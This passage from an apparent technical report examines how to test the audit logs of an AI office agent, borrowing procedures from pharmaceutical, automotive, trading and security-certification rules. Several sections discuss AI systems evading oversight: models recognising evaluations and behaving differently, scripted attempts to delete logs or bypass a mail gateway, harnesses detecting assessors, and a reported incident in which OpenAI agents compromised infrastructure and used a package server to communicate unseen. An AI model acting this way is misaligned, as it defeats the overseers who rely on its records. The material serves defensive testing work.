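A second draft, PIC/S's *Annex 22*, covers AI models that do not learn during use and always give the same output for the same input. Other models, including large language models, "should not be used in critical GMP applications", meaning those that directly affect patients, products or data. For the models it does cover, an expert on the process must set the acceptance criteria before testing begins, and any decision not to retest after a change needs a full justification.

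The exclusion may not last. The draft attracted about 1,300 comments, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. The pharmaceutical engineering society ISPE argued that the guideline should state its expectations for probabilistic models instead of excluding them. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) held an expert workshop, announced in its *Good manufacturing practice multistakeholder workshop* (2026). The agency is now reassessing the exclusion, according to *Annex 22*, a report by the trade publisher GMP Publishing. Minutes from EMA (2026) give early 2027 as the expected publication date.

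The exclusion concerns the model's output, but the harness writes the log. The harness is ordinary software and should write the same entries whenever it receives the same replies. A tester who controls those replies can therefore apply the methods of Annex 11 to the harness, even where regulators reject the model that drives it.

### Automated lane keeping

UN Regulation 157 governs cars that steer themselves within a lane while the driver does something else. Each car must have a device that records the system's activity, and the original 2021 version lists eleven kinds of event to record. They include the system being switched on or off, a request for the driver to take over, the start or end of an emergency manoeuvre, a detected collision, and a severe failure. Entries also give the cause where applicable, such as the driver overriding the system by steering.

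Each entry also has a date and a time accurate to within one second, and the software version at that moment must be identifiable. If several entries share a timestamp, their order must still be clear. The office agent's log has the same one-second precision and needs the same ordering rule.

The manufacturer demonstrates the recorder to a technical service, a testing organisation that works for the approval authority, during an audit of the car's safety design. The data must remain readable after a crash of a defined severity and without the car's main power supply. When storage is full, the recorder overwrites the oldest entries first, subject to national rules on how long they must remain available. It must also be able to signal to the driving system that it is working. The approval authority then considers the recorder as one part of its decision on the whole vehicle type.

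The recorder's list of events can be short, even though roads are unpredictable, because it covers only changes in the driving system's own state. An investigator can use the record to learn whether the driver or the system was in control, but needs other records to learn why a cyclist was in the lane. An agent's log can have a similar core that records the start and end of a run, requests for approval, refusals, and stops by the user. These types of event stay the same whatever task the user sets.

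### Algorithmic trading

EU Delegated Regulation 2017/589, usually called RTS 6, sets the rules for investment firms whose algorithms place orders on financial markets. Its parent law, MiFID II, allows access to trading only with adequate controls. Before a firm deploys or materially updates an algorithm, it must run a conformance test with the trading venue's system. The test checks whether the algorithm interacts with the venue's order matching as intended and correctly processes the data the venue sends.

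The firm must also check that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading. It runs these tests in an environment separate from live trading. The environment may belong to the firm, the venue or a vendor, but the firm remains fully responsible for the tests. A person chosen by senior management authorises the deployment. Regulators can examine the evidence but do not approve each algorithm.

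The conformance test covers orders and market data, and other articles cover the firm's log. High-frequency traders must record every order they submit, including later changes, cancellations and executions, and keep the records for five years. All firms covered by the rules must reconcile their own trading logs with information about outstanding orders from venues, brokers and others, in real time where those parties supply it in real time. Of the requirements in the five fields, this is the closest to the two-way reconciliation in the office agent's test, because each order has to reach the venue, which then has its own record of it.

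Under RTS 6, a firm also load-tests its systems as part of a yearly review, using twice the highest number of messages it handled in the previous six months. For a service that peaks at 5,000 log entries a second, this would mean a test at 10,000. A new agent doesn't have six months of traffic, so its developer would have to start from a trial with a few customers.

### Five conditions behind the procedures

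The five procedures rely to varying degrees on conditions that narrow products usually meet.

| Condition | How narrow products meet it | What the office agent does to it | What restores part of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A closed list of events | A standard or the company's requirements name each event | Each tool accepts endless commands, addresses or texts | Defining events at the tools and gateways |
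| Repeatable behaviour | The same input produces the same action and entry | The model varies its calls on the same task | Scripted replies in place of the model |
| A fixed version | The approval covers a named version | The model, instructions and tools can change separately | Pinned versions, named in every entry |
| A recorded system that cannot affect its record | The product has no route to the stored log | The agent can run commands, and its replies determine which parts of the harness write entries | A log on another machine and an independent record |
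| One responsible operator | One company answers for the tests | The model provider, developer, employer and tool suppliers each control a part | Contracts that give one party the duty to test |

The office agent breaks the repeatability condition more completely than any other. The Common Criteria tests of key generation rely on this condition most clearly. For some methods, ND iTC requires the evaluator to give the device a known seed, have it produce 25 pairs of RSA keys for each combination of settings, and compare them with the output of a program known to be correct. A single different digit reveals a fault, whereas a different result from a live model is almost no evidence of one, because its calls vary even when nothing is wrong.

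A developer can pin the model's version so that the test results apply to a specific model, though that model may still respond differently to the same input. The differences between models in SWE-agent's records suggest that, without pinning, a provider's update could bring back a logging fault the developer thought it had ruled out.

Keeping the version fixed is also not enough if the tool's use changes. In the Pharmaceutical Online article, consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a client whose AI tool classified faults in medicine production by risk. The client had trained it on a site that made sterile products, then used it at a packaging site as well. The words the tool relied on were missing there, so it rated every fault low or medium, including some that should have been high. Each rating looked plausible to the person who approved it, and reviewers noticed the pattern only when they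 compared several months of ratings by site. The client now requires an assessment and a formal change before anyone uses the tool at a new site.

The office agent is easy to change in this way, because an employer can move it from contracts to job applications without altering any software. The log entries would have the same format, but the agent might open much longer files, call other tools and make more requests that have to be refused. A test on contracts alone would not cover those conditions.

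Separating the agent from its log is mainly an engineering task. The draft PIC/S rule that people involved in production should not have administrator rights applies easily to an agent's account. But it will not prevent omissions like SWE-agent's, because a model can cause them without access to the log.

Contracts partly determine who is responsible. The draft Annex 11 lists what a company should agree with its service provider, including incident reports, audits, support during inspections, and a chance to test new versions before their release. An employer could ask the office agent's developer for the same terms. The developer would need similar terms from the model's provider, but may have less power to get them.

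None of the five fields fully meets all these conditions. A trading firm, for example, cannot replay a day in the market and expect the same prices. To deal with this, RTS 6 limits an algorithm's first live trades and requires a yearly review. Regulators can therefore manage without full repeatability, although a trading venue still accepts only a limited set of message types.

### Verdicts step by step

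In the table, "unchanged" means that a tester could use the step on the office agent much as the older field does.

| Step | Verdict | Reason | What to do for the office agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the clock with a reference | Unchanged | The clock does not depend on the task | Set a limit on the error, and use call numbers for the order |
| Test retention and restore a backup | Unchanged | Storage rules treat all entries alike | Let test entries expire, then restore a copy and compare hashes |
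| Test each role's access | Unchanged | Roles and operations form a closed list | Use the 48-cell table, with the agent's account as one role |
| Trigger administrative events | Unchanged | The product has a known set of settings | Change each setting and look for its entry |
| Fill the storage, restart, cut the link | Unchanged | These faults do not depend on the model | Also check whether the agent stops when it should |
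| Trigger every listed event | With changes | One tool accepts unlimited inputs, and the form of a reply can affect logging | Trigger each class many times under each condition, and compare with the gateway |
| Check entries against the manual | With changes | A correctly formatted entry can be false | Compare the fields with an independent record |
| Check both sides of an exchange | With changes | Another company's agent may keep no record the tester can see | Check both sides for the harness's own sub-agents, and one side for others |
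| Test in a separate environment | With changes | Most websites and recipients offer no test version | Build stand-ins, and use the release version of the harness |
| Replay a run exactly | Does not carry over | The model chooses different calls | Replay scripted replies, and judge live runs by their miss rates |
| Approve once for the product's life | Does not carry over | The model, tools and uses keep changing | Approve a named combination of versions and tools |
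| Cover all hazardous situations | Does not carry over | Nobody can list every task that users will set | Log all actions at the interfaces, whether or not anyone considers them hazardous |

The steps that carry over unchanged all concern the people and machines around the agent. They are easy to adopt, so a developer has little excuse for failing them. But they cannot show whether the agent's own actions reached the log, so a developer could pass every one of them with a harness that fails to log 9 per cent of tool calls.

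Triggering each event is the most valuable step to adapt. For the office agent, the Common Criteria rule about "all instances of an event" covers four classes of action, three ways to start one (a user's request, a scheduled job or a sub-agent) and three outcomes (the action succeeds, fails or is refused). This gives 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 combinations, and a tester can trigger every one. Under the Common Criteria, one successful test of each would be enough. For an agent, the tester also needs to cover unusual conditions, such as several calls in one reply, and repeat the tests enough times to find log entries that are lost at random.

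Even the older fields require some checks after a product's first approval. A car maker needs an extension of its approval after certain changes, and the draft Annex 11 requires periodic reviews. But these rules are designed for relevant changes that are occasional and known to the company. The office agent's developer may not learn that a provider has adjusted the model, and a customer can add a tool in an afternoon.

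CEN's draft on logging has providers select events by first identifying hazardous situations, so the verdict on hazardous situations also matters for the law. This method is feasible for lane keeping. The original UN regulation limited the system to 60 kilometres an hour, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. Engineers can list most of what could go wrong in that setting. An office agent, by contrast, might handle a divorce file in the morning and a building's access codes in the afternoon. If its provider logged only the events relevant to the hazardous situations it had identified, the log might contain nothing about one it had missed. Logging every action takes more storage and exposes more private data, but it doesn't require the provider to predict what could go wrong.

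### Restoring a closed list at the agent's interfaces

A developer could object that agents are less mysterious than this suggests. The office agent can write any sentence, but it can act only by calling one of four tools. Everything it does to the outside world passes through a file system, a process, a network connection or a mail server. If the tester lists these interfaces and triggers each one, the list of events is complete again, and the older procedures should work.

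Much of this is right, and the office agent's specification depends on it. A mail server can record who received a contract without interpreting the text, and a trading venue can record an order completely without information about the strategy behind it. For rules about recipients, file paths, amounts or times, a closed list of interfaces gives an auditor nearly everything needed.

The argument depends on three more facts that a tester can check. First, every route must pass through a listed interface. The tester looks for routes that don't, for example by having a script try to open a direct connection from the command tool and confirming that the network blocks it. Second, the list must stay the same. When a customer connects the agent to a calendar, the agent gains a fifth class of action that no test has covered. Third, the interface must record enough detail. This is difficult for web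 requests because encryption hides their content from a proxy unless the agent's machine is set up to let the proxy decrypt them.

Even then, a closed list of interfaces allows an open-ended range of actions. A web request might look up a company's name, order goods, publish a contract or start an agent at a different firm, and the log could show all four as requests to an address with some data attached. OpenAI's agents, for example, used a software package server as a message board. A complete log of that server's interface would have correctly recorded every upload as an upload, but it would not have shown that the agents were communicating with each other.

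A tester could look for a better list at a lower level, such as the few hundred documented system calls through which Linux programs request services from the operating system. But lower-level entries reveal less about what a program is doing. Sending a contract to a stranger and downloading a security update use much the same calls to open a connection and move data. The log would also be enormous and would still miss some actions. For example, a program can map a file into its memory with one call and then read any part of it without making another, so the log would show that the program had access to the file but not which pages it read.

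For most purposes, tool calls are a better level for logging. An entry such as "send this file to this address" is specific enough for an auditor to use and general enough for a tester to list. Commands are the exception because one command can run a script that does hundreds of things. For commands, the tester needs both the tool's entry and the operating system's record of the resulting processes and file activity.

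Because the system can act only through a finite set of interfaces, a log can still record every action taken there, and most log tests measure this completeness. But the developer cannot say in advance what those actions will mean. A mail server's log is enough to check a rule against emailing contracts to unlisted addresses, but checking a rule against revealing a client's negotiating position requires someone to read the email. The developer should name the interfaces and claim only that the log contains every action at them.

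### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a router, a language model may notice that it is being tested and then act differently. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated a random test as more likely to be a test than a random real case about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and 92 per cent for people. Those models are more than a year old, and newer ones may well do better. The result shows that a model can recognise a test when asked, but not that it changes its behaviour when it does.

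For log tests, the effect is limited because the harness writes the entries. Recognition affects only which calls the harness receives.

| Test | Does recognition affect it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted replies | No | No model takes part |
| Altering a copy of the log | No | The tester makes the changes |
| Clock, retention and storage | No | The result depends on other software |
| Access by people's accounts | No | The tester signs in |
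| Live runs that look for unknown omissions | Yes | The model may avoid the calls that cause them |
| Live attempts to reach the log or bypass a gateway | Yes | A model that behaves well in tests may never try |
| Reconstruction of a staged incident | Partly | The agent may not do what the organisers expect, but they can script its actions |

The live runs provide less evidence about normal use if the model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose that 1,000 runs produce no missing entries, which puts the upper bound on the share of faulty runs at 0.3 per cent. If the model recognised the test in 900 of them and behaved unusually carefully, only the other 100 are evidence about normal use, and the bound rises to 3 per cent. The tester does not know which runs the model failed to recognise as tests, or whether there were any.

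Seeded events can reveal to a model that it is being tested. The unique recipient suggested earlier, lawyer+0417@example.org, uses a domain reserved for examples, and a model may well have learned this. Invented contracts between "Company A" and "Company B" have the same problem. For live runs, the tester should register ordinary-looking domains, write realistic documents and hide the identifiers in details such as an invoice number, although this makes the events slightly harder to match.

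For the most serious cases, it is safer to script the misbehavior than to wait for the model to produce it. The tester can script attempts to delete the log, send an email that bypasses the gateway or forge an approval, and then check what each record shows. This tests the harness against conduct that a live model might display only outside a test.

The developer's software could also detect a test without a model's help. In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of using software that detected emissions tests from signals such as steering wheel position and speed, and applied full emissions controls only then. A harness could similarly be written to keep a perfect log only when it detected an assessor's account. Comparing the tested software with the released version would not reveal this, because the same software can behave differently in each setting, as it did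 in Volkswagen's cars. An outside assessor can buy an ordinary customer account, seed some of the events through it without telling the developer, and compare the miss rates for the two accounts.

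## Deciding whether the logs pass, and when to test again

When testing ends, the office agent's developer has miss rates for four classes of action, reports from the verifier, the outcomes of 68 access attempts and the results of two exercises. Someone then has to decide whether to release the product, change it or wait. The log has to pass on each property separately, because averaging the results would hide serious faults. For example, a hash chain that exposes every alteration doesn't help an investigator who needs an entry the harness never wrote.

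### Grading findings by what an investigator would lose

The verdicts "supported", "contradicted" and "undecidable" do not rank faults by importance. Zhao leaves out materiality, the auditing term for whether an error is large enough to influence the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. A practical substitute for logs is to ask what each fault would prevent an investigator from establishing after release:

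- **Blocking:** no surviving record would answer the investigator's question.
- **Major:** only a record outside the log would answer it.
- **Minor:** the log contains the answer, but finding it takes extra work.

| Invented finding | What an investigator could not establish from the log | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Refused email calls have no entry | Whether the agent tried to send a contract | Blocking |
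| An engineer can open clients' contracts without creating an access entry | Who had seen a contract that later leaked | Blocking |
| Staff can hold back an anchor for a day unnoticed | Whether anyone rewrote that day's entries | Blocking |
| Email entries omit blind copies | Who else received a contract, which the mail server's record shows | Major |
| Two file reads in the same second appear in the wrong order | Nothing, once the investigator sorts by call number | Minor |

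The grade depends on the records that will exist in ordinary use. During the test, a proxy copies the traffic between the harness and the model, so the tester can see the refused email calls. If the developer removes that proxy before release, nobody will be able to see such calls in ordinary use.

A log can meet the threshold and still have a blocking fault. The specification allows three missing file reads out of 3,000. If the test included only three reads by sub-agents, and those are the three missing, the log may be failing to record any reads by sub-agents. The tester should therefore look for the cause of each miss, even when the total is acceptable.

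A blocking finding should stop the release until the developer repairs the fault and repeats the test, or removes the action concerned. With a major finding, the developer can release the product if it names the other record in its public claim and keeps that record for as long as it keeps the log. A minor finding needs only a repair date. Zhao also advises auditors to report a lost log as a finding separate from the verdict. If the office agent's network proxy stops recording during the test, for example, the developer should find out why.

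### No missed emails in 300 tests

The log recorded all 300 test emails, which supports the specification's claim about the test itself. But the release decision depends on later use, where the true miss rate could be anywhere from zero to about 1 per cent. The developer's limit of 0.1 per cent lies within that range, so the claim that the log will stay within the limit is undecidable from this result. The same is true of commands and web requests, even if the log recorded all of those.

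Zhao asks who should bear the uncertainty when a record doesn't show what happened. Before a release, the developer should, because the developer can still reduce it and a client whose contract goes astray cannot.

More tests could settle the matter. Another 2,695 emails without a miss would bring the upper bound on the loss rate below 0.1 per cent, and a script sending one every two seconds would finish in an hour and a half. Reaching the same bound would take 1,495 more commands and 1,795 more web requests, also without a miss. The tester has to decide beforehand what to do if an entry goes missing. If the tester responds to one miss by extending the test to 4,740 emails in total, and passes the log if no other entry is missing, a log that loses exactly 0.1 per cent of emails has two chances to pass. Its probability of passing rises from 5 to about 7.6 per cent.

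The developer could instead release the agent without its email tool. The tester would need to confirm that the agent cannot send email another way, such as by running a mail program from the command line or using a webmail site. Removing the tool also changes the list of tools the model receives, which may change how it calls the other tools, so the tester should repeat the live runs. Customers would have to email the contract summaries themselves.

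The developer could also keep the tool and make the mail server's record a permanent part of the product. If the server writes its record before it delivers each email, no email can leave through it unrecorded. An investigator could then identify the recipients even when the log has lost the entry. If the log and the server's record each missed 1 per cent of emails independently, both would miss the same email once in 10,000 emails. That estimate would be far too low if a single fault, such as a full disk, could affect both. The server would have no record of refused emails, so the developer could claim only that every delivered email has a record.

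For the office agent, it is best to start with more tests because they take little effort. The gateway record is worth adding whatever the results. Removing the tool makes sense if the tests show a loss that the developer cannot repair in time.

### The evidence file

An assessor should be able to repeat the judgement months later without asking the original tester what happened. That requires a file with at least these items:

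| Item | What the assessor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Specification and dated amendments | Check that thresholds and exclusions came before the results |
| Versions of the model, harness, tools, standing instructions and log format | Identify the product that the verdict covers |
| List of seeded events, with scripts | Run the same test again |
| Raw log exports and their hashes | Confirm that nobody tidied the log before the comparison |
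| Independent records, with the writer of each | Judge whether the agent or harness could have changed them |
| Comparison program and its exemptions | Obtain the same number of misses |
| Failed tests, fixes and repeat tests | See how many attempts preceded the pass |
| Grades and decision, with names | Question the people responsible |

The exemptions belong in the file because they can greatly change how many clean records the comparison flags, as Dai and colleagues found. The program also needs fixed versions of the software it relies on. Zhao published a rerun of a scoring tool that followed this principle, and its script reproduced the full output byte for byte.

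Developers are most tempted to leave out failed tests. A log that loses one email in 200 has a 22 per cent chance of passing the 300-email test. If the developer runs the test five times and keeps only the best result, that chance rises to about 72 per cent.

Zhao's worksheet for a single claim has two fields that would improve most test reports, one for gaps and next steps and one for what still can't be established, such as whether an approver understood what they approved. Zhao recommends that operators keep the completed worksheet with the public claim. To check the whole file, the developer can give it to an engineer who took no part in the test and compare that engineer's verdict with the original one.

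### Developers, outside assessors and regulators

| Assessor | Access | Skill | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Source code, log store and every component | Knows the harness, but may share its designers' assumptions | Wants to release the product |
| Outside assessor | Whatever the contract or law provides | Can bring experience of other systems, but must learn this one | Depends on who pays, sets the scope and edits the report |
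| Regulator | Whatever its legal powers cover | May need outside experts | Has no commercial interest in the release |

Self-assessment is the only practical choice for tests that run every day, but developers have an incentive to pass themselves. In CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, state legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan argues, "We cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework." An outside assessor can reduce this problem, but only if the developer agrees to suitable terms.

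The terms of the investigation into OpenAI's 2026 incident by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, illustrate the difficulty. OpenAI chose the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July. The parties agreed on seven questions, including whether the cybersecurity benchmark had contributed to the agents' behaviour, which OpenAI had asked them to cover. They excluded the extent of the security compromise, the effectiveness of safeguards, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, said in an article carried by The Indian Express that the agents' compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure, much of which fell outside the period, was probably more important for judging the incident's severity.

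OpenAI initially gave the three researchers two days on site, then invited them back twice, for six days in all. It supplied more data each time they pointed out gaps in the evidence, but they could read the logs only in its offices. One of them, Ajeya Cotra, said they had learned only on the last day about the complex way the agents organised themselves. METR had estimated that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

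The researchers could not search OpenAI's infrastructure directly or run the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated and said was also unavailable to its own researchers. The transcripts lacked times for individual actions, so METR reconstructed the times and checked its method against 20 exact ones that OpenAI retrieved. Most transcripts were also missing a small part of the agent's activity.

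METR measured that gap by choosing 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and searching the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. It estimated that the transcripts contained a little over 90 per cent of the activity on the board. An assessor of the office agent could run the same check on 100 random emails from the mail server's record before relying on any export the developer supplies.

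OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report, but METR could state whether it considered the redactions important. METR took no payment, though it accepted free computing credits. METR acknowledges that concern about discouraging companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its drafting and editing, but it stands by its conclusions. METR and Redwood later reported gaps in OpenAI's agent monitoring and had not verified the company's fixes, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

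A test before release can avoid most of these limits because it uses invented data and the specification defines its scope. The contract should let the assessor add seeded events, read the log store directly, repeat failed tests after repairs and publish every verdict, including "undecidable".

### Laws and agreements on outside checks

Several recent laws and agreements deal with outside checks of AI developers, but none legally requires anyone to test an agent's log.

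The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* comes closest. From 2028, it requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. These developers are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so the requirement would not apply to a firm that builds an office agent on someone else's model. The auditor must be competent and have no financial interest in the developer, and its payment cannot depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work.

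The audit covers compliance with the Act's section on safety frameworks. That section does not mention logs, but a framework must explain how the developer manages the risk that a model used internally will circumvent oversight. If the framework relies on logs for this, an auditor would have good reason to test them. The developer may forbid the auditor to copy or remove materials. The evidence file would then have to stay with the developer, but the auditor should at least ask to keep the file's hashes.

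California's AB 1405 regulates AI auditors but does not require developers to hire them. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that from 2029 only registered auditors may conduct covered audits, which assess controls, processes or systems necessary for compliance with state law. An executive order has brought some deadlines forward by about a year. A log test would count as a covered audit if the logging were necessary to comply with state law, but a test of a developer's promise to customers probably would not. The independence rules are useful whether or not a test is covered. Auditors cannot evaluate their own earlier work, or assign anyone to an audit who had material responsibility for its subject at the audited company in the previous 12 months. They must keep reports and supporting documents for at least ten years.

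Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, but this power does not specifically extend to the logs of products built on them. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so a company that signed it has no legal duty under it to let anyone test its logs. CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* reports that President Trump described the accord as a way for companies to "self-police".

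### What should trigger a new test

The legal idea of a substantial modification is too narrow to serve as the trigger for a new log test. In CEN's draft, as in the AI Act, it excludes changes planned in the initial conformity assessment, which could include a year of model updates. Any of those updates could introduce calls that the harness fails to log. The test specification should therefore have its own list:

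| Change | What could go wrong | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Model or standing instructions | The model sends calls in a form the harness does not log | Live runs, compared with the model traffic |
| Harness | Entries disappear or contain wrong values | All scripted events and conditions, failure tests, a sample of live runs |
| New or altered tool | A class of action has no entry or independent record | The revised specification, seeded events for the tool, live runs |
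| Log format | Fields disappear, or old entries no longer verify | Fields, exports, and tamper tests on old and new entries |
| Storage, retention or signing keys | Entries or anchors are lost in the move | Counts and hashes before and after, then outage, access and tamper tests |
| New use, such as sorting job applications | Longer files and different refusals expose an old fault | Live runs on the new tasks |

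A program can detect an unannounced model update by comparing the versions in new log entries with those in the evidence file, and alert staff when they differ. It will miss an update if the provider keeps the same version identifier, so the developer also needs regular live runs and a contract that requires the provider to give notice of updates.

Scripted tests need no live model, so they can run on every build, meaning each new version of the software. For the office agent, these tests would trigger each of the 36 combinations of action, starting point and outcome once, then each condition known to have caused omissions. The same run can alter a copy of the log, repeat the 68 access attempts and compare an export with the store. A blocking finding should stop the build from going further.

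Such a short test will usually miss rare, random losses. Combining a hundred clean runs of 60 events from successive builds does not solve this, because each run tests a different version. The developer still needs to test each release candidate with the full set of seeded events, live runs and a load test. A reconstruction exercise takes staff away from other work for days, so it makes more sense to hold one once a year and after major changes to the log's format or search tools.
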